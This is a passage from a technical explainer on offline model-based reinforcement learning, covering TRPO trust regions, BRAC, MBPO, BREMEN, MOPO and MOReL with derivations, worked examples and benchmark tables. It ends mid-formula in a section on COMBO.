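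$$\eta(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t\sim\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The trouble is that the average runs over states that $\pi'$ will visit, and nobody has run $\pi'$ yet. The *surrogate objective* takes the states from the old policy and only the actions from the new one:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi,\;a_t\sim\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

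Samples from the old policy are enough to estimate this, if each one gets the weight $\pi'(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$.

To see why a small step keeps the estimate valid, imagine running both policies from the same start with the same random numbers, so that they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step. Until they first differ they are in the same state, and the surrogate values that first difference correctly. It goes wrong only about later differences, which happen in states the old policy might not have reached. Two differences in one run have a probability of order $\alpha^2$. Halving the step therefore halves the expected gain but cuts the error to about a quarter, and some step is small enough for the gain to win. With $\alpha$ as the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ as the largest advantage in absolute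 value, Schulman and colleagues proved that

$$\eta(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a condition on KL divergence, since $\alpha^2$ is at most half the largest KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues use a looser version without the factor of one half. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the same theory to training language models, includes this factor.

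The guarantee does not cover the step sizes used in practice. Schulman and colleagues limit the KL divergence to 0.01 per update. By Pinsker's inequality, $\alpha$ is then at most 0.071, and with a discount of 0.99 the surrogate may overstate the new return by as much as $198\,A_{\max}$. If the largest advantage is one point on a 100-point scale, that is an error of 198 points. A tighter bound from an intermediate step in their proof reduces this to about 25 points, which is still a lot for one update. Steps small enough for the theorem to guarantee improvement would make training extremely slow.

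TRPO therefore drops the theoretical penalty and solves a constrained problem at each update: maximise the surrogate, subject to an *average* KL divergence of at most $\delta$ over the visited states. The computation has three stages:

1. Approximate the surrogate by a linear function of the policy's parameters and the KL divergence by a quadratic one, and solve for the best direction.
2. Find the longest step in that direction that the quadratic approximation allows.
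3. Check the real surrogate and the real KL divergence at that point, and shorten the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit.

Without the third stage, a step was occasionally so large that performance collapsed. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence is the squared shift in the mean action divided by $2\sigma^2$, so a limit of 0.01 lets the mean move by up to $0.14\sigma$ per update.

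Averaging the divergence over states is an approximation, because the theorem uses the maximum. Schulman and colleagues could enforce the maximum only on a cart-pole balancing task, where the results were similar but learning was somewhat slower. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later gave a bound based on the average, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used such a bound to limit how much performance can drop in one step. A fixed limit on the divergence was also more dependable than a fixed penalty weight. With the penalty, simulated one-legged and two-legged robots never learned to move forward.

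### Three anchors

A trust region keeps the policy close to an anchor. TRPO uses the previous policy as its anchor, which makes sense when every update has fresh samples from the real system. In model-based training, the samples are rollouts in the model, so the surrogate objective estimates the return *in the model*. A small step keeps that estimate accurate, but if the model is wrong, the real return can still be very different. The anchor also moves with every update, so many small steps can take the policy far from the data.

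*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO; Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) runs TRPO inside an ensemble of dynamics models. A randomly chosen model predicts each step of a rollout, so the policy cannot rely on any one model's errors for long. Every five updates, the algorithm checks the share of models in which the policy has improved. If that share stays below 70% for 25 updates, training pauses and the robot collects new data, usually 3,000 steps. ME-TRPO matched model-free methods with about a hundredth of the data. When a single model replaced the ensemble in training a simulated swimming robot, the return in the model rose during each round of updates while the real return fell. The KL limit was in force throughout, so it did not prevent the policy from exploiting the model's errors.

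The behaviour policy is a better anchor for offline work because it stays where the data are. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) studied this choice without a dynamics model in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their framework, BRAC, first fits a *cloned policy* to the recorded actions, since the true behaviour policy is usually unknown. It then subtracts a penalty from every reward,

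$$r(s,a) - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_b(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $D$ a measure of divergence and $\beta$ a weight. A policy that plans to enter a state where it must depart from the data pays for that in advance. Penalising only the current action, and not future ones, worked slightly less well. The choice of divergence hardly mattered: four kinds, KL among them, performed about equally on four simulated robots once Wu and colleagues had tuned the weight for each.

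The quality of this anchor depends on the people or programs that produced the log. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested how much the anchor's quality matters by replacing the behaviour policy with policies cloned from better or worse parts of the data. The trained policy was always about as good as its anchor or better, but better anchors led to much better trained policies.

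The previous *trajectory distribution* is an anchor for a different kind of model. In *guided policy search*, Levine and Abbeel (2014) fit a separate linear model to each time step of a movement, from a handful of real runs, as they describe in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*. Such models are easy to fit and easy to optimise, but they hold only close to the runs that produced them. An unconstrained optimiser can compute a controller that leaves this region at once, and Levine and Abbeel warn that it then quickly falls into unstable and costly states. They require

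$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\tau)\,\|\,\hat p(\tau)\big) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is a whole trajectory, $p$ its distribution under the new controller and $\hat p$ its distribution under the old one. Both distributions use the same fitted dynamics, which cancel in the ratio. What remains is the KL divergence between the controllers' actions, summed over all time steps and averaged over the states that the new controller visits. The optimiser enforces the limit by adding a cost for actions that the old controller would rarely take, and adjusts the weight of that cost until the divergence is close to $\epsilon$.

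After each update, Levine and Abbeel's method collects new runs from the robot, refits the linear models to them, and measures the next KL limit from the controller that produced them. A neural network learns to imitate the resulting controllers, so the robot never has to run a half-trained network. *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015) reports the procedure on a physical robot, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) keeps both the refitted models and the KL limit. A fixed log provides no new runs for refitting, so the method as it stands allows only the first update.

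### A bound with both kinds of error

Janner and colleagues combined model error and policy movement in one inequality, the return bound for *model-based policy optimisation* (MBPO). Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the model's one-step error in total variation, averaged over the behaviour policy's states and actions at the worst time step. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy in any state, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute value. Then

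$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The telescoping lemma requires the model's error on the new policy's states, whereas the MBPO bound requires it only on recorded states but adds terms in $\varepsilon_\pi$. The proof compares the new policy's real return with the behaviour policy's real return, then compares the behaviour policy's real return with the new policy's return in the model. Both comparisons include the difference between the two policies, which is why $\varepsilon_\pi$ has a factor of two.

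With a discount of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the amount in brackets is $19{,}800\,\varepsilon_m + 40{,}000\,\varepsilon_\pi$. The proof allows for negative rewards, and half this amount is enough when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But even if the model has no error on the recorded data, the bound gives no useful guarantee once $\varepsilon_\pi$ reaches 0.005, which means the new policy acts differently about once in 200 steps. The halved amount is then 100, the whole range of the return.

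The bound is so severe because it treats the model as worthless wherever the two policies differ. Janner and colleagues found instead that the error grew gradually as the policies diverged. They replaced the worst case with an estimate, in which the error on the new policy's states is $\varepsilon_m$ plus $\varepsilon_\pi$ times a measured slope. This version can justify short model rollouts, whereas the original, taken literally, rules out using the model at all. However, the estimate is no longer a guarantee, and measuring the slope takes data from the later policies, which an offline learner doesn't have.

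### Close actions, distant states

A limit on actions in each state is a weaker restriction than it looks, because small differences can accumulate over time. Suppose a vehicle's action is the distance it moves sideways in each step, and the recorded actions are pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A new policy adds a steady bias of $0.14\sigma$ to each action. The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.01 in every state, so a single action is almost no evidence of which policy chose it. Over many steps, however, the noise largely cancels while the bias adds up, and the vehicle drifts steadily to one side.

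| Steps | Average offset | Spread of positions (standard deviation) | Total variation distance between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.14\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | 0.06 |
| 100 | $14\sigma$ | $10\sigma$ | 0.52 |
| 400 | $57\sigma$ | $20\sigma$ | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | $141\sigma$ | $32\sigma$ | 0.97 |

After 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, the vehicle is almost always somewhere that rarely appears in the log. This is harmless on an empty floor, where the dynamics are the same everywhere, but not next to a wall. Feedback also matters, because a stable gait tends to cancel small deviations, while a robot that is starting to fall amplifies them.

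Janner and colleagues prove that the distance between the two state distributions after $t$ steps is at most $t$ times the one-step distance. (They state this for KL divergence, but the proof uses total variation, and the vehicle example violates the KL version at the first step, where the distance is 0.06 and the KL divergence only 0.01.) Their algorithm, MBPO, deals with drift by keeping rollouts short. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and may last only one or a few steps. MBPO puts no limit on the policy. On Hopper, single-step rollouts were hard to beat, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Short rollouts keep training near the data, but the finished policy still has to run for whole episodes. MBPO could rely on new real data to correct it.

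Guided policy search handles drift more directly, because it limits the sum over the trajectory. For the vehicle, that sum grows by 0.01 per step, so a limit of 1 would allow the bias for 100 steps but not for 1,000. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitor the states instead of limiting the policy. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they end a rollout early when a learned score indicates that it has left the region the data support.

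### BREMEN: a cloned start and small steps

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) combined a behaviour-policy anchor with TRPO steps inside a learned model. Their paper, *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, introduced the algorithm BREMEN, which has no penalty for leaving the data. Offline, it works as follows:

1. Train five dynamics models on the log, each to minimise the squared error of its predicted next state.
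2. Train a cloned policy to reproduce the recorded actions.
3. Start the new policy at the clone, with Gaussian noise added to its actions.
4. Simulate rollouts from the current policy, with a randomly chosen model predicting each step. They last up to 250 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, and up to 1,000 for Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.
5. Take one TRPO step on those rollouts, with a KL limit of $\delta$ from the *previous* policy, and return to stage 4.

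The data enter the policy only through its starting point. Matsushima and colleagues call this implicit regularisation and support it with a bound. After $T$ steps,

$$\varepsilon_\pi \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{clone}}} + T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\delta},$$

where $D_{\text{clone}}$ is the largest KL divergence between the behaviour policy and its clone. (Their Proposition 1 writes the first term with the cloning loss, which comes to the same thing.) The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the clone and then to each step, and adds up the distances. It assumes an idealised version of the algorithm in which the limit holds in every state, not just on average.

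The second term is the drift from the clone, and under the experimental settings it far exceeds 1, the maximum total variation distance. For Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, $\delta$ was 0.05, so each step adds $\sqrt{0.025} = 0.158$. The term passes 1 after seven steps and reaches about 988 over the 6,250 steps of offline training. For HalfCheetah, with a limit of 0.1, it passes 1 after five steps and ends at about 1,398. Keeping the drift below 0.1 over 6,250 steps would take a limit of about $5\times10^{-10}$, a hundred million times smaller than 0.05. The drift from the first step alone is enough to leave the MBPO bound with no guarantee.

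Loose inequalities are only part of the problem, because small steps can add up to a large change in the policy. A KL limit of 0.05 per step lets the mean action move by up to 0.32 standard deviations each time. If 6,250 steps of that size pointed in random directions, the mean would typically end up 25 standard deviations from where it began. The limit therefore lets the policy go almost anywhere, and whether it stays near the data has to be measured.

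Using logs of a million transitions, Matsushima and colleagues tracked the policy's KL divergence from the data-collecting policy and the model's error on predicted next states during training. Policies that started from the clone tended to stay closer to the data-collecting policy, with a smaller rise in model error, than those that did not. Variants with an explicit KL penalty towards the clone moved farther away, but they also lacked the cloned start. The comparison therefore shows that a cloned start alone can keep a policy closer than a penalty alone, but it doesn't test the two together.

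### Results by size of log

The main offline test used logs from partly trained policies on the four simulated robots. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The BRAC results are for the variant that samples several actions and takes the one with the highest learned value.

| Transitions | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | Cloned policy | 1,321 | 4,281 | 1,341 | 1,421 |
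| 1M | BRAC | 2,369 | 7,320 | 1,916 | 2,409 |
| 1M | ME-TRPO, offline | 1,258 | 1,804 | 518 | 211 |
| 1M | BREMEN | 3,328 | 8,055 | 2,058 | 2,346 |
| 100K | Cloned policy | 1,330 | 4,266 | 1,322 | 1,426 |
| 100K | BRAC | −226 | 2,332 | 1,422 | 2,164 |
| 100K | ME-TRPO, offline | 974 | 2 | 307 | 10 |
| 100K | BREMEN | 1,633 | 6,095 | 2,191 | 2,132 |
| 50K | Cloned policy | 1,270 | 4,230 | 1,249 | 1,420 |
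| 50K | BRAC | −843 | −590 | 1,276 | 903 |
| 50K | ME-TRPO, offline | 938 | −73 | 152 | 176 |
| 50K | BREMEN | 1,347 | 5,823 | 1,632 | 2,280 |

With a million transitions, BREMEN clearly leads on Ant and HalfCheetah, and is level with BRAC on the other two robots given the spread between runs. Its advantage is larger on small logs, where BRAC often scores below the clone. Part of that may be due to tuning, since BRAC used one setting per robot for every log size, and Wu and colleagues had already found it hard to get consistent results from small datasets. Some of BREMEN's gains on small logs are also uncertain. On Ant with 50,000 transitions, it scores 1,347 with a standard deviation of 283 between runs, so it may be no better than the clone, which scores 1,270.

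The comparison with ME-TRPO is the most informative about trust regions. ME-TRPO also takes KL-limited steps inside an ensemble, but it does not start from a behavior-cloned policy, and offline it scored below the cloned policy in all twelve cases. Small steps and an ensemble had worked when the robot could collect new data every few updates, but without new data, success seems to depend on the starting policy.

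BREMEN did worse than BRAC on Walker2d when the logs included noisy and random actions. On four such datasets, it scored between 1,402 and 2,299, compared with 3,079 to 3,372 for BRAC. Matsushima and colleagues note that BREMEN's model error was relatively large on Walker2d even without the noise, and suggest that this is connected to the low scores. If they are right, the model error curve would have been a useful warning.

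### When the log is random

Starting from a clone makes sense only if the behaviour policy was worth cloning. Matsushima and colleagues also trained on a million transitions of uniformly random actions, and ME-TRPO averaged 2,221 on Ant while BREMEN averaged 905. The Ant robot earns 1 point per step for holding its body at the right height, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. A clone of random actions outputs their average, which is close to no action, and it scored 989. BREMEN's policy had probably learned little more than to stand still.

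A likely reason is that random actions make a poor anchor but fairly good training data for a model, at least near the states they reach. The model could then be accurate for policies far from the clone, and ME-TRPO was not kept from reaching them. This fits the finding that behaviour regularisation depends on the quality of its anchor, but it can't fully explain the results. On HalfCheetah, the clone of random data scored −2, yet BREMEN reached 3,627, against 2,701 for ME-TRPO. BREMEN's step limit was twice as large there, which may have helped it move further from the clone. Every method scored poorly on Hopper and Walker2d. ME-TRPO's result on Ant varied widely, with a standard deviation of 665 over five runs.

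Collecting new data can improve a bad anchor. Matsushima and colleagues had BREMEN collect 100,000 or 200,000 transitions per round and clone its latest policy after each batch. It learned to control the robots from scratch in five to ten rounds.

### Signs of a badly set limit

A limit that is too tight leaves the policy where it started. When this happens, the policy's return is no better than the clone's, as on Ant with random data, and its KL divergence from the clone hardly grows during training. If the log covers a wide range of actions, a looser limit is worth trying.

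If the limit is too loose, the policy improves less than the models predict. Levine and Abbeel therefore adjust the step size $\epsilon$ automatically after each round of real runs, by comparing the improvement that the fitted models predicted with the improvement that the robot achieved. An offline learner has no real runs to compare with, but it can still use ME-TRPO's check and stop when the policy no longer improves in most of the models. It can also track the policy's divergence from the clone and the uncertainty along its rollouts. All of these checks can miss an error that the models share.

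Training sometimes fails to enforce the limit. BEAR, an earlier offline method, raises its penalty weight whenever the policy is too far from the data and lowers it otherwise. When Wu and colleagues re-created it with the recommended setting, the weight kept rising throughout training because the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. The constraint therefore acted as a large penalty, and a fixed weight did slightly better. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports a similar failure in policies that generate actions by a gradual denoising process. With a target KL divergence of 0.1 on two simulated manipulation tasks, a separate penalty term let the actual divergence drift well above the target, and the success rate fell. Building the limit into the policy update kept the divergence close to the target. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies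 via Adjoint Matching* (2026) also limits each update of such a policy, to keep it where the learned value estimate is reliable. These last two methods guard against errors in learned values rather than in a dynamics model, but in both settings it is useful to log the divergence that training produces as well as the target.

The learned values are a poor guide to the right setting. Wu and colleagues compared these values with real performance across many settings and found that they did not indicate which policy was better, even when the values looked reasonable. The team chose its penalty weights by running the policies in the simulator. Matsushima and colleagues searched over five step limits from 0.001 to 1.0 in experiments where the policy could collect new data, and reused the chosen values offline. Both approaches require running the policy, which someone with only logged data cannot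 do.

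## Penalising or blocking uncertain states during training

A limit on policy movement applies even where the model is accurate, so it can needlessly hold the policy back when the logged data comes from a poor controller. This may have happened when BREMEN learned from random actions. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, restrict the policy only where the model is uncertain. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's estimated error. MOReL ends the simulated run when the policy reaches a state and action where the model is not known to be accurate, and assigns the worst possible rewards from then on. Both are forms of *pessimism*, which means valuing a policy by a lower estimate of its return wherever the model is uncertain.

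### The penalised reward in MOPO

MOPO needs an error estimate $u(s,a)$ for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call the estimate *admissible* if it is never smaller than the model's true one-step error:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat T(s,a),\,T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

The policy then trains in the model with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

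where this value of $\lambda$ is for rewards between 0 and 1. The weight converts an error in probability into a loss of return. With a discount of 0.99 it is 99, so an error of 0.01 costs 0.99 points, almost the whole reward for that step.

The return under the penalised reward is a lower bound on the real return, and the proof follows from the telescoping lemma. Rearranged, the lemma gives the real return as an average over rollouts in the model, with each step corrected by the model's error in value, $G$:

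$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\, G(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Nobody can compute $G$, because it depends on the real value function. But $|G|$ is at most the one-step error divided by $1-\gamma$, so $\gamma G$ is at most $\lambda u$. Putting $\lambda u$ in its place can only lower the right-hand side:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] = \tilde\eta(\pi).$$

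Every term on the right-hand side now comes from the model and the error estimate. The estimate has to hold at every state and action, including those far from the logged data, because training steers the policy towards states and actions where the penalised reward is too high.

A lower bound alone would be easy to get, since a huge penalty everywhere also provides one. Theorem 4.4 in *MOPO* limits how much the pessimism can cost. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of error estimates along the policy's rollouts in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then

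$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\big[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big].$$

For any competing policy $\pi$, the proof is a chain of four steps:

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde\eta(\pi) \;=\; \hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first inequality is the lower bound. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the penalised reward, and the equality writes out the penalty. The last holds because the model underestimates the value of $\pi$ by at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The error therefore counts twice, once as a penalty and once as a possible underestimate.

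Some invented policies show what the theorem promises at a discount of 0.99.

| Policy | Real return | Average error estimate per step | Deduction $2\lambda\epsilon_u$ | Return the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 60 | 0.0005 | 9.9 | 50.1 |
| Modest departure from the log | 90 | 0.001 | 19.8 | 70.2 |
| Bold departure | 98 | 0.005 | 99 | −1 |

The learned policy will have a real return of at least 70.2, the best figure in the last column, even if nobody knows which policy that figure comes from. Yu and colleagues emphasise that the algorithm automatically balances the gain from leaving the data against the risk. The first row gives a minimum. The model should be accurate where the behaviour policy goes, so the learned policy should do at least nearly as well as the behaviour policy. The theorem is demanding, since an average error of half a percent, in the last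 row, leaves no useful guarantee.

### Where MOPO's practice departs from its theory

Nobody has an admissible error estimate for a neural network model, so MOPO uses the largest variance that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. The theoretical value of $\lambda$ no longer applies either, because $u$ is not a probability under this substitution. They therefore tune $\lambda$, making it larger if the heuristic underestimates the error and smaller if it overestimates the error.

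On D4RL, they chose weights from 0.5 to 5. For most datasets they tried weights of 1 and 5 with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, and kept the combination whose final policy performed best. This selection, like the choice of BRAC's penalty weights, relied on running the policies in the target system.

The training loop follows MBPO, but stores the simulated transitions with their penalised rewards. A standard model-free algorithm then updates the policy on batches of 5% recorded and 95% simulated transitions. The penalty can influence earlier decisions even though the rollouts are short, because the learned value function includes expected penalties in later states.

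### MOPO's results

D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets, four each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d: *random* data from an untrained policy, *medium* data from a partly trained one, *mixed* data containing everything recorded while a policy was learning, and *medium-expert* data, which adds expert data to weaker data. MOPO had the highest score on all three mixed datasets. On the mixed Hopper dataset, it scored 67.5, against 49.8 for MBPO, which has no penalty, and 11.8 for behaviour cloning.

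On medium-expert Hopper, however, MOPO scored 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. MBPO averaged 56.0 on the same data, with wide variation between runs, so adding the penalty seems to have lowered the score. MOPO also did poorly on medium logs, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the recorded actions. That explanation fits medium-expert Hopper less well, because MOReL, which also uses a learned model, later scored 108.7 on it. The problem is probably MOPO's penalty or training procedure.

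MOPO's best results came from tasks that required leaving the data. For *halfcheetah-jump*, Yu and colleagues recorded a HalfCheetah learning to run, then recalculated the rewards to favour jumping as high as possible. Under the new reward, the best recorded episode scored 1,809, MOPO's policy scored 4,017, and the best model-free method, a version of BRAC, scored 1,070. Staying close to the behaviour policy was a poor strategy because that policy had never tried to jump. In *ant-angle*, the data came from an Ant running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at 30 degrees to that direction. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode.

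The penalty made a large difference on both tasks. Without it, the average return on halfcheetah-jump fell to −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across runs, and on ant-angle it fell to 19. On the mixed HalfCheetah log, removing the penalty left the average return almost unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 35 to 429. Yu and colleagues also tried using the model's true error, computed with the simulator, as the penalty. This raised the return on mixed HalfCheetah from 6,406 to 6,984 but slightly lowered it on halfcheetah-jump, so the heuristic penalty was not the main limit on returns in these two tasks. For the jumping and angle tasks, the rollouts used random actions instead of the policy's own because that worked better. This departs from the theory and complicates the results on those tasks.

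MOPO was less successful on tasks that required larger departures from the data. When Yu and colleagues turned the Ant's target direction to 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, below the best recorded episode's 3,169. At 60 degrees it scored 841, about the recorded average, and at 90 degrees it lost points. In a simulator of HIV treatment, where the actions are doses of two drugs, it scored 13,485, which was twice the recorded average but below the best recorded episode and about half the score of an algorithm that could experiment freely.

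### The hard stop in MOReL

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) replaces the graded penalty with a yes-or-no decision. Its *unknown state-action detector* labels a pair $(s,a)$ as known if it can guarantee that the model's one-step error there is at most $\alpha$ in total variation. It labels all other pairs as unknown, even those where the model is accurate.

The policy trains in a modified model with one extra state, called HALT. A known state-action pair leads to the model's predicted next state. An unknown pair always leads to HALT, which the policy can never leave. Each step in HALT earns $-\kappa$. In the theoretical analysis, this reward is $-r_{\max}$, the lowest possible when rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

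Theorem 1 bounds a policy's return in this pessimistic model, $\eta_p(\pi)$, from both sides. Let $\delta_0$ be the total variation distance between the real distribution of starting states and the learned one, and let $T_U$ be the *hitting time*, the step at which the policy first meets an unknown pair in the real system. Then

$$\eta_p(\pi) \le \eta(\pi) + \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_0 + \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

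$$\eta_p(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_0 - \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U}\big].$$

The proof introduces an intermediate system with the real dynamics and the HALT state. A run in this system matches a real run until the policy reaches an unknown pair. After that, the real run can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step, while the halted run earns $-r_{\max}$. Their returns therefore differ by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted by the time taken to reach the unknown pair, which gives the hitting-time term. Replacing the real dynamics with the learned ones then adds the terms in $\delta_0$ and $\alpha$, by the same reasoning as in the simulation lemma. The upper bound has no hitting-time term because adding HALT can only lower a return.

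Corollary 3 applies this to the policy that MOReL learns. With enough data for $\delta_0$ and $\alpha$ to vanish, and a perfect optimiser, its return falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U}\big],$$

where $T_U$ is now the hitting time of the *best* policy. With a discount of 0.99 and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front is 200, the whole range of possible returns from −100 to 100. If the best policy first meets unknown territory at step 50, the shortfall may be as large as $200 \times 0.99^{50} = 121$. At step 500, it is at most 1.3. The bound also averages over runs, so if the best policy meets unknown territory at step 50 in one run out of ten and never in the others, the figure is 12.1. A log therefore needs to cover the early part of a good policy's behaviour most thoroughly.

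Earlier analyses used the share of time the best policy spends outside the data. If the best policy enters unknown states at step 50 and stays in them, the bound based on this share, in Corollary 3, is 12,100, a hundred times larger than the one based on the hitting time.

Kidambi and colleagues use an example to prove that no other offline method can do much better in the worst case. The example is a corridor of states with three actions in each, where only one action leads onward and all the reward is at the far end. The logged data include the right actions for the first state and the end of the corridor, but not for the states in between. A learner can only guess there, and will almost never reach the reward. The lower bound on the shortfall matches the time-share version of the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. With a discount of 0.99, the stated formulas for the two bounds differ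 by a factor of 37. The constants are also rough, since the share of time spent outside the data in the example is nearly eight times the value stated in the proposition. The result shows how the unavoidable loss grows with the horizon, but not how large it will be on a given robot.

### MOReL in practice

The practical detector measures the largest distance between any two mean predictions in an ensemble of four networks and labels a state-action pair unknown if that distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is another setting that has to be tuned. Small disagreement between the networks does not guarantee a small prediction error, so Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to the implementation.

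Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on 20 simulated logs of a million transitions each, collected as in the BRAC experiments. It had the best average return on 12 of them: all five for Ant, all five for Hopper and two of the five for Walker2d. On the logs collected by a partly trained policy alone, it reached 3,663 for Ant and 3,642 for Hopper, compared with 2,839 and 2,774 for the best earlier methods. It came second on all five HalfCheetah logs, trailing the best method by about 200 to 500 points out of 6,000.

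Policies trained in the same kind of model without HALT often matched the earlier methods at first. After a few hundred updates, their real return could fall sharply, notably on Hopper and HalfCheetah, whereas MOReL's rose almost steadily. The return in the pessimistic model followed the real return closely and never greatly exceeded it, so the lower bound held up in these simulators even though the detector was heuristic.

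Logs from an untrained policy gave much weaker results. On Ant, MOReL scored 1,001, about the score for standing still. ME-TRPO, which has no stop, had averaged 2,221 on a similar log of random actions. The experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a stop that blocks most of the state space would produce this result.

### A soft penalty and a hard stop on the same decision

Suppose a robot can either stay on familiar ground and earn 0.5 per step forever, for a return of 50 at a discount of 0.99, or cross a patch that the log doesn't cover, earning nothing on the way and 1 per step afterwards. The soft penalty uses the theoretical weight of 99. The hard stop treats any step with an error estimate above 0.05 as unknown and gives −1 per step after the halt. The table shows the return each method assigns to crossing, and the robot crosses if this exceeds 50.

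| Patch | Error estimate per step | Soft penalty | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.10 | 67.6, cross | −99, stay |
| 10 steps | 0.10 | −4.2, stay | −99, stay |
| 3 steps | 0.04 | 85.3, cross | 97.0, cross |
| 20 steps | 0.04 | 9.7, stay | 81.8, cross |

On the short patch with an error of 0.10, the soft penalty allows a brief risk that the hard stop forbids. If the estimate is admissible, crossing is the right choice, because even if the robot fails with probability 0.1 at each of the three steps and earns nothing after a failure, its expected return is 70.7, compared with 50 for staying. But if the estimate is wrong and the patch is a hole, crossing earns 0.

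A hard stop is stricter than a soft penalty above its threshold and more lenient below it. The 20-step patch has an error of 0.04, just under the threshold, so the hard stop deducts nothing, while the soft penalty adds up over the 20 steps. If the robot's true probability of failing is 0.04 at each step, crossing is worth only 36.2. Theorem 1 accounts for this risk through the term in $\alpha$, but that term is in the guarantee, not in the reward that the policy trains on.

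Yu and colleagues argue for a penalty rather than a stop because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. MOPO beat MOReL on halfcheetah-jump, 4,017 to 3,229, but lost narrowly on ant-angle and by a wide margin on most of D4RL. The methods also differ in their policy optimisers and uncertainty measures, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using a penalty instead of a stop.

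### Pessimism in the value function

Both methods depend on an uncertainty estimate. *COMBO* (2021) does without one. It plotted MOPO's estimate against the model's true error on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle and found that the estimate predicted the error poorly. COMBO leaves the simulated rewards alone and changes how the algorithm learns the *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Training lowers the values of pairs from rollouts in the model and raises those of recorded pairs. For a small problem with one table entry per pair, each update amounts to

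$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \text{usual update} - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

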